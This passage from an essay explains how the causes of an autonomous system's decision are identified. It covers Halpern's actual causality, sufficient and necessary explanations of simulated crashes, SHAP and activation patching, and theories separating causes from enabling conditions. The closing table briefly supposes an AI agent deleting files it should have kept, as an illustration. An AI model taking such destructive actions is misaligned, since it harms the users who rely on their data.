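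The participants also mentioned purposes without being asked. Of the 361 plain descriptions, 38% contained phrases such as "in order to" or "waited to". Of the other answers, 73% combined at least two kinds of explanation. Some experiments cannot detect such mixtures. *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?*, for example, showed participants 34 picture stories about a robot called iCub and had them place each explanation on a scale between mechanical and mental. A participant who thought both applied could only choose a point in between.

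Counterfactual explanations may have been rated poorly partly because the prompt asked people to rewrite the scene rather than say why the car acted as it did. One answer that raters disliked said only that the car could have kept going and maybe hit the people walking. In an earlier experiment by Celar and Byrne, participants were more satisfied with counterfactual than mechanistic explanations of an algorithm that judged whether someone was over the alcohol limit for driving. Gyevnar and colleagues suggest that people see such an algorithm as a simple rule and a self-driving car as an agent with goals. That is plausible, but the wording of the prompt could account for some of the difference.

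The study's conclusion that it makes no difference whether the driver is human also needs qualifying. The researchers told half of the 54 writers that the blue car was self-driving, and told the other half only that it was a "car". Raters found no difference in quality or purpose between the two sets of answers. But the questions to the raters always described the car as self-driving. The study therefore shows that explanations written with an ordinary car in mind also satisfy people as explanations of a self-driving one, but not whether people would want something different from a human driver.

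### Satisfying explanations and true ones

De Graaf and Malle's recommendation goes beyond these findings. People use the language of beliefs and desires for machines and often like explanations that mention goals, but that doesn't make such an explanation true of a given machine. The driving study could not have tested whether such explanations are true, because participants explained the actions of an animated car and had no access to the workings of any real system.

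Suppose that raters watched an animation of the car case and read the explanation "it kept going to avoid being hit from behind". They would probably like it because it mentions a goal. It is also close to the truth, since the car behind made braking risky. But if a wiring fault had kept the car going, the animation would look the same, and raters would have no reason to mark the explanation down.

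Thellman and de Graaf describe an experiment in which 155 people watched a video of a person moving a ball from one cup to another while a robot called Pepper was looking the other way. To explain what the robot then did, 19% said it believed the human was deceiving it. This is probably false, because robots arguably have no beliefs about people's beliefs. In a later negotiation, the participants who gave this explanation were also less willing to accept seemingly unfair offers from the robot.

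According to *Towards Explainable Goal Recognition Using Weight of Evidence (WoE)* (2024), research of this kind studies how people explain one another's behaviour, not what really causes it, and beliefs and desires may not cause even human actions. The language people use also does not show what they think a machine is. Someone can complain that a laptop won't talk to the printer without believing that the laptop has a mind. Datteri (2025), in *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots*, finds that few studies of human–robot interaction explicitly investigate whether people believe that robots have minds.

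The recommendation could still be right for many systems. We can fairly translate the car's calculation as "It thought there was only a one in a thousand chance that this was a person, and it wanted to avoid a rear-end collision", if we use "thought" and "wanted" loosely. But somebody has to check the translation against the software, because listeners can't.

Whether such explanations make a system safer is a separate question. Gyevnar and colleagues say it is still unclear how much teleological explanations help people predict what a vehicle will do. They also warn that a company could use mentalistic language to draw attention away from its designers. For example, "The car judged that braking was riskier" leaves out the people who chose the costs. An engineer who relied on this explanation might also adjust the cost of braking when they should be investigating why a woman carrying packages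 got a score of 0.001.

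## How is the cause of a system's decision identified?

People can like an explanation of a machine's decision without being able to tell whether it is true. To test the explanation, engineers have to change something and see whether the decision changes too. A structural causal model sets out what they could change, as a set of variables with equations stating how each depends on the others.

The car case needs two more numbers for such a model. Suppose that without the packages the classifier would have given a probability of 0.6 that the object was a person, and that without the car close behind, hard braking would have cost only 0.2. The equations are then:

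- *score* = 0.001 if she carries packages, and 0.6 if she doesn't
- *cost of braking* = 2 if another car follows closely, and 0.2 if none does
- *decision* = continue if 1,000 × *score* is less than *cost of braking*, and otherwise brake
- *collision* = yes if the decision is to continue and the car has no backup brake, and otherwise no

An intervention replaces one equation with a fixed value and leaves the others unchanged. This is how the model represents the experiments in Woodward's account. For example, if an engineer fixes the score, it no longer depends on what the pedestrian is carrying.

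Varying the packages and the following car gives four scenes:

| Packages? | Car close behind? | Expected cost of continuing | Cost of braking | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 1 | 2 | Continue |
| No | Yes | 600 | 2 | Brake |
| Yes | No | 1 | 0.2 | Brake |
| No | No | 600 | 0.2 | Brake |

The car continues only in the first scene. Both facts therefore pass the "but for" test that courts use, because the car would have braked if either the packages or the car behind it had been absent.

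### When either factor would have been enough

The but-for test goes wrong when another cause would have produced the outcome anyway. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, describes a forest that burns down after lightning strikes a tree and an arsonist drops a lit match. If either alone would have been enough to burn the forest, removing just one would not have prevented the fire, so neither is a cause under the but-for test.

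In 2001 Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of an "actual cause", meaning a cause of one particular event, that handles such cases. In Halpern's 2015 version, a fact or a combination of facts is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. The facts and the outcome all occurred.
2. Changing the facts would have prevented the outcome, possibly with some other variables held at the values they actually had.
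3. No smaller part of the combination meets the first two conditions.

Removing either the lightning or the match alone would not prevent the fire, but removing both would. The cause is therefore the combination, and the lightning and the match are each part of it. If the forest had needed both to burn, each would have been a cause by itself, as the packages and the following car are.

Holding other variables fixed matters when one factor produces the outcome before another can. In Halpern's other main example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock shatters it, and Billy's would have done so a moment later. Since Billy's rock did not hit the bottle, we can hold that fixed and remove Suzy's throw. The bottle then survives, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because if we remove it, Suzy's rock still shatters the bottle, whatever we hold fixed.

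This verdict depends on including a variable for whose rock hit the bottle. A model with only the two throws and the bottle has the same structure as the forest fire model, so it does not distinguish Suzy's throw from Billy's. Halpern says he knows of no convincing way to argue that a definition of causation is the right one, so he tests his on examples.

### Obstacles as on-off variables

*Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues, 2026) applies this framework to a simulated self-driving car that is steered by a neural network and crashes on a track full of obstacles. The researchers treat the network as a black box and only rerun the simulation with some of the obstacles missing. Each obstacle is a variable with the value 1 if present and 0 if absent. The outcome *O* is 1 if the car fails in the same way as in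 the original run, here by crashing at the same obstacle, and 0 if it doesn't.

They define two kinds of explanation:

- A sufficient explanation is a minimal set of obstacles that reproduces the failure by itself. Start from the empty track, with every obstacle at 0, and set only these to 1. Then *O* = 1.
- A necessary explanation is a minimal set of obstacles whose removal changes the outcome. Start from the original scene, with every obstacle at 1, and set only these to 0. Then *O* = 0.

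"Minimal" means that no smaller set inside it would do the same. One crash can have several explanations of each kind.

In one example, a car hits obstacle 6. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are enough to reproduce the crash, and so are 1, 5 and 6. Removing only obstacle 3 from the full scene therefore doesn't change the outcome, because 1, 5 and 6 remain. Removing both 1 and 3 does, although those two obstacles alone would not have produced the crash.

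In the car case, the packages and the following car together form the only minimal sufficient set. Each is also a necessary explanation by itself, since removing either one makes the car brake. A test team therefore needs both to reproduce the decision. If the team included only the packages, the car would brake, and the team might wrongly conclude that the packages had nothing to do with the accident.

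### Reproducing a failure and avoiding it

Yaacov and colleagues argue that engineers want explanations so they can reproduce a failure or avoid it. Sufficient explanations help them reproduce it, for instance to create more test cases when failures are rare, and necessary explanations help them avoid it.

An engineer who can reproduce a failure may still not know how to avoid it, because the original scene may contain another sufficient set. Suppose the car also had a smear on its camera lens that would have kept the score at 0.001 even without the packages. The packages and the following car would still reproduce the decision with a clean lens, but removing only the packages on the evening of the accident would not have changed it. The necessary explanations are now the following car alone and the combination of the packages and the smear. If the engineer reproduced the failure with a clean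 lens and then trained the classifier to recognise people with packages, the smear would remain and could cause another accident.

Both definitions are weaker than they may sound. Yaacov and colleagues' definition compares a sufficient set only with the empty track, although they describe the set as enough for the failure even if everything else changes. An extra obstacle might steer the car away from the crash, so engineers have to rerun each new test scene. *O* becomes 0 whenever the car no longer fails in the same way, even if a removal makes it hit a different obstacle, so somebody also has to check that the new run is safe.

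### Searching by degree of responsibility

Finding these sets by trying every possibility is slow. Nineteen obstacles have 524,288 subsets, and testing each subset takes a simulation run. Yaacov and colleagues speed up the search for a necessary explanation by first estimating each obstacle's degree of responsibility, which is 1 divided by the size of the smallest necessary explanation that contains the obstacle, or 0 if none does.

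*Responsibility and Blame*, by Chockler and Halpern, introduces the measure and illustrates it with voting. If a candidate wins 6–5, any one of her voters could have reversed the result by switching sides, so each has a responsibility of 1. If she wins 11–0, reversing the result takes six switches, and each voter's responsibility is 1/6. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) warns that these numbers do not behave like probabilities. In the 6–5 vote, for example, they add up to 6. In the car case with the smeared lens, the following car has a responsibility of 1, while the packages and the smear have 1/2 each.

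The search has four steps:

1. Run 50 simulations, each with a random selection of obstacles changed.
2. Among the selections that changed the outcome, discard any that contain a smaller one, and estimate each obstacle's responsibility from the sizes of the rest.
3. Remove obstacles from the original scene, starting with the most responsible, until the outcome changes.
4. Look among the removed obstacles for a minimal set that still changes it.

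The estimates affect only the order of the search. Poor estimates make the search slower, but it still finds a necessary explanation if one exists.

Tests of the guided search used 1,500 failing scenes from two driving simulators, LiteRacer and the more realistic MetaDrive, with 15 to 19 obstacles in each scene. The obstacle that the car hit stayed in place, since removing it would be a trivial answer. The guided search took fewer runs than an exhaustive one for every track and number of obstacles, but the size of the reduction varied widely. It needed 97 runs instead of 447 on one LiteRacer track with 18 obstacles, 2,305 instead of 3,169 on another with 19, and 324 instead of 340 on a curved MetaDrive track.

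They then tested whether necessary explanations help avoid failures. The task was to take a failing scene and find a similar one without the failure, using 400 simulation runs. Their method used a third of the runs to find necessary explanations and the rest to move the obstacles in those explanations. They compared it with random changes and with DeCaF, an earlier method that learns a model of the system's behaviour from previous runs.

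In LiteRacer, their method and random changes always succeeded, while DeCaF sometimes failed. In MetaDrive, no method always succeeded, but theirs succeeded most often. Its clearer advantage was that it changed the scene less. On a short, narrow LiteRacer track with 19 obstacles, the average distance between the new scene and the original was 0.42, compared with 0.67 for DeCaF and 1.03 for random changes. Their method made the smallest changes in 74 of the 75 combinations of track and obstacle count. This is good evidence that necessary explanations pick out the obstacles that matter, at least in simulations where only the car moves.

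### What LIME and SHAP measure

Engineers more often use feature attribution, which gives each part of an input a score for its contribution to a single output. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced one such method, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). To explain how a classifier labels a photograph, LIME makes many copies of the photograph with different patches greyed out and runs the classifier on each. It then fits a simple linear formula *g* to the classifier's outputs *f*, choosing the weights that minimise

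Σ π(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))²

where *z* is one of the copies and π(*z*) is larger for copies closer to the original. The weights in *g* are the explanation. In the car case, the patches showing the packages would presumably get negative weights for "person".

Such weights can reveal a bad classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues examined one that sorted online posts into Christian and atheist with 94% accuracy, and found that it relied on words such as "Posting", which appears in message headers. In the training data, 99% of the posts containing that word were in the atheist group. Ribeiro and colleagues also acknowledge that if a classifier's behaviour is highly non-linear even near the input, there may be no linear formula that describes it faithfully.

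SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, borrows a formula from game theory. It adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each changes the output when it joins. With two features, the score of the first is

φ₁ = ½ [*v*(1) − *v*(none)] + ½ [*v*(1 and 2) − *v*(2)]

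where *v* is the output with only those features present. Suppose the output is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The table compares the resulting scores with the causal measures above.

| | Packages and following car (both needed) | Lightning and match (either enough) |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal sufficient sets | The two together | Each by itself |
| Minimal necessary sets | Each by itself | The two together |
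| Degree of responsibility of each | 1 | 1/2 |
| SHAP score of each | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The SHAP scores are the same in both columns, even though removing one factor prevents the outcome only in the first. The scores are correct under SHAP's rule for dividing credit, but an engineer cannot tell from them which factors to remove to prevent the outcome.

Some SHAP scores do not measure a feature's causal effect on the model's output. Calculating *v* requires a decision about how to handle absent features. Lundberg and Lee define *v* as the expected output given the features that are present, which depends on how features are related in the data. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, show the problem with a model that outputs its first input and ignores its second. In their data the two inputs always match, and are 0 or 1 equally often. If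 both are 1, learning only the second raises the expected output from 1/2 to 1. The second input therefore gets a score of 1/4, although changing it would never change the output.

If we instead fill in absent features at random from the data, regardless of the values of the present ones, the ignored input gets a score of 0. This amounts to intervening on the model's inputs. Lundberg and Lee used it as a convenient approximation, but Janzing and colleagues argue that it is the right calculation. One drawback, described in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020), is that it runs the model on combinations of features unlike anything in the data. A classifier's response to half of one street scene pasted onto half of another may tell us little about how it classifies real ones.

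A feature attribution is not a causal claim about the model if it fills in absent features with values that usually accompany the present ones, or if it comes from a linear formula that fits the model badly. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) states that most attribution methods measure associations and become causal only under assumptions that researchers rarely state. It also cites a comparison of six methods in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

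A causal claim can be true of a model without being true of the world. *CAS* (2026) points out that a feature can be highly predictive because it is a proxy for something else. For example, a classifier might raise its score for the presence of a person whenever it detects a pushchair. The pushchair would then be a cause of the high score, but placing an empty pushchair in the road would not cause a person to be there.

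### Changing values inside the network

Researchers with access to a neural network can also intervene on its activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. In activation patching, they run the network on two inputs, copy some activations from the first run into the second, and see whether the second run's output changes to match the first's.

*Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) applies this method to three models that turn camera images and a written instruction into the movements of a robot arm. In a typical test, the model is told to pick up an apple in one run and a banana in the other. The researchers made more than 775,000 such patches and measured how far each one moved the arm's planned path towards the other object. In MolmoBot, copying only what the movement-planning part reads from layer 24, one of 36 layers, moved the path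 more than half of the way. Most other layers had little effect.

To test what information that layer carries, the researchers started with a run in which the apple was on the left, the banana was on the right and the instruction was to pick up the apple. They then copied in the layer's activations from a run with the banana on the left and an instruction to pick up the banana. If the layer carried the object's name, the arm should have turned right, towards the banana. It hardly turned, which suggests that the layer carries the object's location. Copying activations at the object's name in earlier layers did redirect the arm.

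The researchers checked the result by changing the model itself. A version of MolmoBot that read only layers 23 to 25 succeeded in 46.7% of 3,000 simulated tasks, compared with 46.9% for the original. When they adapted the original to read only layer 12, success fell to 17.8%, but when they adapted it to read only layer 24, success was 44.5%. The results are strong for the models tested, although the patches covered only the first moment of each task and 13 pairs of objects.

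Engineers could use the same technique on a car that uses a single network to turn camera input into braking commands. They could copy activations from a run without the packages into the run with the packages, one layer at a time, to find where their presence makes a difference.

Patching can also mislead, because it may put a network into a state that no real input would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with a circle in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose all of a network's natural states lie within a distance of 1 from the centre, including (1, 0) and (0, 1). Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, about 1.41 from the centre. Grant and colleagues found unnatural states with all three of the common intervention methods they examined.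 Some of these states are harmless, but others can activate pathways the network doesn't normally use, and those pathways may produce the behaviour the researchers expected to see.

Researchers can check feature attributions by intervening on a model's internals. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, used SHAP and two related methods to score 116 internal features of GPT-2 Small, an early language model, as it processed film reviews. They then altered each feature and measured how much the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" changed. The methods' scores agreed with one another fairly well, with rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80. But SHAP's scores had a correlation of only 0.28 with the size of the measured effects, and no statistically significant correlation with their direction. The set-up may partly explain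 the gap, because the attribution methods were explaining a small separate classifier that read GPT-2's features, not GPT-2 itself. Still, agreement between attribution methods is weak evidence that any of them has found a cause.

### What the answer depends on

Whoever builds a causal model chooses its variables, and that choice can change which events count as causes. Halpern shows this with the fire that either the lightning or the match could have started. If the model also records whether the fire started from the match alone, the lightning alone or both, the lightning and the match are each causes in their own right. If it records only whether there was a match without lightning, the lightning is a cause and the match isn't part of one. Halpern considers this an advantage, because the variables reflect what the modeller cares about. Accident investigators should be more cautious, since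 a manufacturer that chose the variables could leave out its own decisions. In the tests by Yaacov and colleagues, only obstacles are variables, so no explanation can include how the developers trained the controller.

The cause identified also depends on the scene used for comparison. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by the same group, compares each crash with an empty track of the same shape. In the car case, the pedestrian was compared with one carrying nothing. If we instead compared her with a pedestrian behind a large umbrella who scored 0.0015, the car would continue in both scenes, and the packages would no longer appear to make a difference.

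Identifying a cause also requires deciding what counts as the same failure. Elimelech and colleagues describe a crash in which removing one obstacle made the car crash somewhere else. If any crash counted as the same failure, the search could return an explanation of the wrong crash. If only an identical path counted, almost any change to the scene would seem to prevent the failure. They recommend grouping crashes by the obstacle the car hits, but leave the choice to the user.

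The amount of computation required is a further limit. In the same paper, an exhaustive search for sufficient explanations took a median of 64 simulation runs with six obstacles and 1,152 with fifteen. A search guided by responsibility reduced the median to 399 with fifteen obstacles, but with six it took 237 runs, more than the exhaustive search.

Activation patching takes a lot of computation for a similar reason, since each layer and position needs its own run. A faster method estimates all the effects at once from the network's gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in each activation. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, compared these estimates with real patches in two robot models. The estimates were close for GR00T N1.7 but unreliable for π0.5, so engineers who use this method on a new model need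 to check it against some real patches.

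## What separates an enabling condition from a cause?

In the car case, the but-for test treats the packages and the missing backup brake alike, yet the missing brake seems only to have made the collision possible. The usual example of this problem is a fire. It would not have happened without the spark, or without oxygen, but hardly anyone would say that the oxygen caused it.

### Mill and Mackie on the full set of conditions

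John Stuart Mill thought it was arbitrary to single out one condition as the cause. In *Of The Law Of Universal Causation*, a chapter of his *System of Logic* (1843), he considers a man who eats a certain dish and dies. People say that the dish killed him, but his death also depended on his constitution, his health at the time and perhaps even the weather. For Mill, the real cause is all of these conditions together. People pick out the dish because eating it was an event that completed the set of conditions, while the others were already in place.

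People don't follow even that rule consistently, and Mill called their choices "capricious". These choices often depend on the speaker's purpose. If we want to hold a chairman responsible for a new law, we may say that his casting vote caused everything that followed from it, although his vote counted for no more than anyone else's.

Mill included absences among the conditions, but he denied that they produce anything. If an army is surprised because the sentinel was off his post, the sentinel's absence did not create the enemy or put the soldiers to sleep. It was only the absence of something that would have prevented the surprise. Mill proposed to cover all such conditions with one phrase, "the absence of counteracting causes". This shortens the list for a logician, but an accident investigator needs every missing safeguard listed because somebody could add each one.

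Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, described more exactly how each condition is related to the outcome. Suppose experts conclude that a short-circuit caused a house fire. They know that it wasn't necessary, since an overturned oil stove could also have set the house alight. Nor was it sufficient, since nothing would have burned without inflammable material nearby, or with a sprinkler in the right place. The short-circuit was an essential part of one set of conditions that together were enough for a fire. Mackie called this an INUS condition, meaning an Insufficient but Necessary part of a set that is Unnecessary but Sufficient. In symbols, *A* is an INUS condition of *P* if, for some *X* and *Y*,

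*P* occurs if and only if (*A* and *X*) or *Y*

and neither *A* nor *X* is enough for *P* by itself. In the car case, *A* could be the packages, *X* the following car together with the missing backup brake, and *Y* every other set of conditions that would have led to a collision, such as a wiring fault in a car with no backup.

The definition doesn't separate causes from enabling conditions, because the missing brake and the missing sprinkler in the house fire also meet it. Mackie separated them with what he called a causal field, the range of cases that someone takes for granted when asking for a cause. Someone who asks "What causes influenza?" may want to know why some human beings get it and others don't, and the virus is then part of the answer. They may instead want to know why only some people exposed to the virus fall ill. The virus is then part of the field, so it can't be the answer.

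### What is abnormal or deliberate

The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued in 1959 that people choose causes more sensibly than Mill allowed. *Causes versus enabling conditions* (Cheng and Novick, 1991) describes the two contrasts that Hart and Honoré thought important. One is between what is normal and abnormal for the thing in question. Oxygen is normal in a house, so it doesn't count as the cause of a house fire. But if a laboratory takes special care to keep oxygen out of an experiment, and some gets in and a fire starts, we can sensibly say the oxygen caused the fire.

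The other contrast is between a free, deliberate human action and everything else. In *Causes, enablers, and the law*, Frosch, Cowley and Johnson-Laird describe a case in which a contractor negligently left a lift shaft open and unguarded. A boy who knew that the lift wasn't there invited the plaintiff to step in. The court decided that the boy's free action broke the causal link between the contractor and the injury. Another court held that some gun manufacturers had caused murders by oversupplying shops in states with weak gun laws, although the murderers had also acted freely.

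"Normal" can mean either common or proper, and the choice can change how we classify the car's missing backup brake. If no car on the market has one, its absence is common and counts as an enabling condition, but if regulations require one, its absence is improper and counts as a cause. The first meaning is awkward for safety, because a dangerous omission would stop counting as a cause once every manufacturer made it.

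Cheng and Novick object to both meanings. Common things can be causes, as when sunlight causes skin cancer or gravity makes things fall. The other meaning gives an odd result when dandelions and daffodils grow side by side in a garden. If the gardener wants only the daffodils, sunlight would cause the dandelions to grow but only enable the daffodils to grow.

### A difference in probability

Cheng and Novick propose that a cause is a factor that makes a noticeable difference to how often the effect occurs:

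Δ*P* = *P*(effect, given the factor) − *P*(effect, given its absence)

Oxygen also makes fire more likely, so this can't be the whole answer. Goldvarg and Johnson-Laird (1999) object in *Reasoning with Causal Relations* that such definitions apply equally to causes and enabling conditions. Cheng and Novick's solution is to calculate Δ*P* only over a focal set, the cases that the question implicitly compares. Someone who asks what caused a forest fire is comparing that day with other days in the forest. Δ*P* can be calculated for lightning, which struck on only some of those days, but not for oxygen, which was present on all of them.

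A factor that is constant in the focal set is an enabling condition if it makes a difference in some other set of cases. A factor that makes no difference in any set, such as the stones on the forest floor, is causally irrelevant.

Suppose the manufacturer in the car case has records of 1,000 evening encounters between its cars and a pedestrian in the road. None of the cars had a backup brake. Packages half hid the pedestrian in 100 of these encounters, and another car was close behind in 400. Both were true in 40 encounters, all of which ended in a collision, and no other encounters did. A second manufacturer uses the same software but fits a backup brake. In its records of 40 encounters with both packages and a car close behind, none ended in a collision.

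| Factor | Δ*P* in the first manufacturer's 1,000 encounters | Δ*P* in the 80 encounters, from both manufacturers, with packages and a following car |
|---|---|---|
| Packages | 40/100 − 0/900 = 0.4 | None, because they were always present |
| Following car | 40/400 − 0/600 = 0.1 | None, because it was always present |
| No backup brake | None, because no car had one | 40/40 − 0/40 = 1 |

The packages are a cause in the first set and an enabling condition in the second, while the reverse is true of the missing brake. If 50 of the pedestrians in the first set wore red coats and the car hit 2 of them, red coats have a Δ*P* of 2/50 − 38/950 = 0, so they are causally irrelevant unless they make a difference in some other set.

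Cheng and Novick also define a Δ*P* for two factors acting together. It measures how much more difference one factor makes when the other is present:

[*P*(both) − *P*(first only)] − [*P*(second only) − *P*(neither)]

For the packages and the following car, this is (40/40 − 0/60) − (0/360 − 0/540) = 1. This joint score, with no collisions in the other three groups, shows that collisions in these records required both factors. The separate scores of 0.4 and 0.1 could wrongly suggest that either factor sometimes leads to a collision without the other.

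Cheng and Novick's first experiment tested whether people call something a cause simply because the person asking doesn't know about it. Seventy-six students read about Joan, whose garden flourishes while some of her neighbours' plants are brown and shrivelled. In one version Joan's mother asks what makes the plants grow so well, and in the other an alien who knows little about plants asks. The students told the alien more. Watering was mentioned by 66% to the alien and 32% to the mother, and sunlight by 26% to the alien and 5% to the mother.

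Who had asked made almost no difference to how the students then sorted the factors into causes and mere conditions. In both groups, 90% called watering a cause but only about 20% called sunlight a cause, although all of them knew plants need both. The sun shone on every yard, whereas only some neighbours watered theirs. An explanation can therefore leave out a cause the listener already knows about, or mention a condition the listener doesn't know about.

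The second experiment tested normality. Seventy-eight students read about corn that grew only in fields with rich soil, and about dandelions that grew only where there was sunlight. In the corn story, 90% called nutrients a cause and 12% called sunlight one. In the dandelion story, 7% called nutrients a cause and 93% called sunlight one. These percentages leave out students who understood the question as a different comparison, but including them did not change the pattern. The answers did not depend on whether rich soil or sunlight was common or rare in the story, or on whether anyone wanted the plants.

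That is good evidence against normality in questions about soil and sunlight, but weaker evidence in questions about people's actions, which can break rules. Bar-Asher Siegal, Bassel and Hagmayer (2021) cite several studies in which people more readily blamed an effect on an action that broke a norm than on one that followed it, even when the effect needed both. So people might call the missing brake a cause if the manufacturer broke a rule by leaving it out, even if its whole fleet lacked one.

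### Different possibilities

The psychologists Eugenia Goldvarg and Philip Johnson-Laird think that "cause" and "enable" differ in meaning. In *Naive causality* (2001), they write that people understand each word by imagining which combinations of events it leaves possible, with the effect never coming before the cause.

| Combination | If *A* causes *B* | If *A* enables *B* |
|---|---|---|
| *A* and *B* | Possible | Possible |
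| *A* without *B* | Impossible | Possible |
| *B* without *A* | Possible | Impossible |
| Neither | Possible | Possible |

A cause is thus sufficient for its effect, while an enabling condition is normally necessary for it. If *A* is the only possible cause of *B*, then *B* also cannot occur without *A*. A weak enabling condition leaves all four combinations of *A* and *B* occurring or not occurring possible.

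The theory doesn't require enabling conditions to be constant. For example, a petrol tank may sometimes contain explosive vapour. Either a spark or a naked flame will set the vapour off, but nothing will explode without vapour. The vapour therefore enables the explosion and the spark causes it, even though both come and go. In a container where sparks occur from time to time, and where either vapour or gunpowder could explode, the spark is the enabling condition and the vapour or gunpowder is the cause.

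In one of Goldvarg and Johnson-Laird's experiments, 20 students read statements such as one saying that a new fuel "will allow" an engine to survive a test, and listed which combinations of events were possible and impossible. For "cause", they mostly gave the combinations that the theory predicted. The match was weaker for "allow", because unexpectedly many students said that the only possibilities were both events happening or neither happening. On that reading, "allow" means the same as "cause" when there is only one possible cause.

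In one story from another experiment, a new fertiliser makes poor flowers grow remarkably well given good sunlight, but without good sunlight they don't grow well even with the fertiliser. A matching story swapped the two factors. Students were asked which factor brought about the growth and which made it possible, and they gave the predicted answer 85% of the time. Since neither factor was constant, Cheng and Novick's account doesn't explain this result without a further assumption, for instance that readers consider only the sunny cases when they read "given good sunlight".

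In 2005 Gregory Kuhnmünch and Sieghard Beller replied that the wording had produced the result. In every version of the fertiliser story, the word "given" introduces the enabling condition and "if" introduces the cause. When Kuhnmünch and Beller separated the wording from the possibilities, people relied strongly on the wording and not on the possibilities.

Frosch and colleagues tested the theory again with stories that have no such cue. In one, Mary throws a lighted cigarette into a bush, and just as it is going out Laura deliberately throws petrol on it. The fire burns down a neighbour's house. The researchers gave six such stories to a total of 86 students in three experiments. The students rated people like Laura as causes more than people like Mary. They also held people like Laura more responsible, gave them longer prison sentences and made them pay more in damages. The order in which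 the first two experiments described the two actions had no reliable effect on who counted as the cause.

These results answer the objection about "given", but they don't show that people were comparing possibilities. Laura acts deliberately and Mary seems careless, so Hart and Honoré would also have predicted that people would pick Laura. The wording also mattered at least once, in the first experiment, when students didn't consistently distinguish cause from enabler in a story about faulty car brakes and the researchers had to rewrite the story.

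In *Causation, the Law, and Mental Models*, Johnson-Laird and Bucciarelli (2023) argue that the law should stop using the but-for test because the test treats enabling conditions as causes. In their example, a man would not have hit his head on the dashboard if he had worn a seat belt, but they say his failure to wear it only enabled the injury. This reasoning seems to classify the missing backup brake correctly, as an enabling condition, but the theory gives a less clear answer for the car case as a whole.

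With the simplifying assumptions of the car case, and with a pedestrian in the road, a collision happens if and only if the car continues and has no backup brake. Neither factor can lead to a collision without the other, so the theory treats them as joint causes. We can change that by adding other ways to crash:

- **The main brakes sometimes fail, but backup brakes never do.** A car with a backup never crashes, whereas one without a backup may crash even if it decides to brake. The missing backup is therefore the enabling condition, and the decision to continue is the cause.
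- **Backup brakes sometimes fail, but the main brakes never do.** A car that decides to brake never crashes, whereas one that continues may crash even with a backup. The decision is now the enabling condition, and the missing backup is the cause.

In both versions the same car hits the same pedestrian after the same calculation. The labels depend on how reliable the equipment is in other situations, which is useful to know but isn't what most people mean when they ask what caused this collision.

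The theory also assumes that a cause always produces its effect when the enabling conditions are present, which is a problem for systems that behave partly at random. Johnson-Laird and Bucciarelli reply that people say the coronavirus causes Covid-19 while knowing that some carriers never fall ill, and that hidden factors explain the exceptions. In software that uses a random-number generator, the hidden factor may be the number it drew. That number would explain the exception but wouldn't help anyone predict the next one. It is more informative to report how much the cause changes the probability of the effect.

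### Triggers, structures and enablers of reasons

In his 1988 book *Explaining Behavior*, the philosopher Fred Dretske drew a different distinction, between triggering and structuring causes. A triggering cause sets off a process, and a structuring cause explains why the trigger has the effect it does. Suppose a terrorist wires a bomb to the ignition of a general's car. The general triggers the explosion by turning the key, but the terrorist's wiring explains why turning the key sets off a bomb instead of just starting the engine.

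In the car case, the sight of the half-hidden pedestrian triggered the low score, and the low score triggered the decision to continue. The designers' choice of costs was a structuring cause, because it set the threshold for braking. The classifier's training was another, because it determined what score such a pedestrian would get.

A structuring cause is an earlier event that often explains an enabling condition, which is a standing state. The missing backup brake is an enabling condition, and somebody's decision to leave it out is the structuring cause. An investigator who has listed the enabling conditions can therefore ask how each one came about, and will often find a decision someone made months before the accident.

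Reasons have enabling conditions of their own. In *Ethics Without Principles* (2004), Jonathan Dancy considers a promise. That I promised to do something is a reason to do it, but only if nobody forced me to promise. The absence of force is not a second reason for keeping the promise. It allows the promise to count as a reason. (This differs from Malle's enabling factors, which explain how someone succeeded in doing what they intended.)

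The car's low score was a good reason to continue only if the classifier was well calibrated. If one in fifty of the objects it scored at 0.001 were people, the true expected cost of continuing would be 20, not 1, and the car should have braked. Good calibration does not itself count in favour of continuing, and the car's sum has no term for it. A log of the sum would therefore show which considerations the car counted, but not whether it should have counted them.

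### Changing the comparison

Many conditions that make an autonomous system's behaviour possible are constant in the system's own records. Each can become a cause, in Cheng and Novick's sense, when someone widens the comparison to include cases where that condition differs. The second row of the table adds a software example, in which an AI agent deletes files it should have kept.

| Factor | Enabling condition when the comparison is with | Cause when the comparison is with |
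|---|---|---|
| Permission to drive after dark | Other evenings under the same permission | Cars that may drive only in daylight |
| A tool that lets the agent delete files | Other tasks it performed with the same tool | The same tasks without the tool |
| The braking threshold of 0.002 | Other encounters with the same software | Software with a threshold of 0.0005 |
| Few training images of people with packages | Other encounters with the same classifier | A classifier trained on many such images, if it scores them higher |
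| No backup brake | Other cars in the same fleet | Cars that have one |

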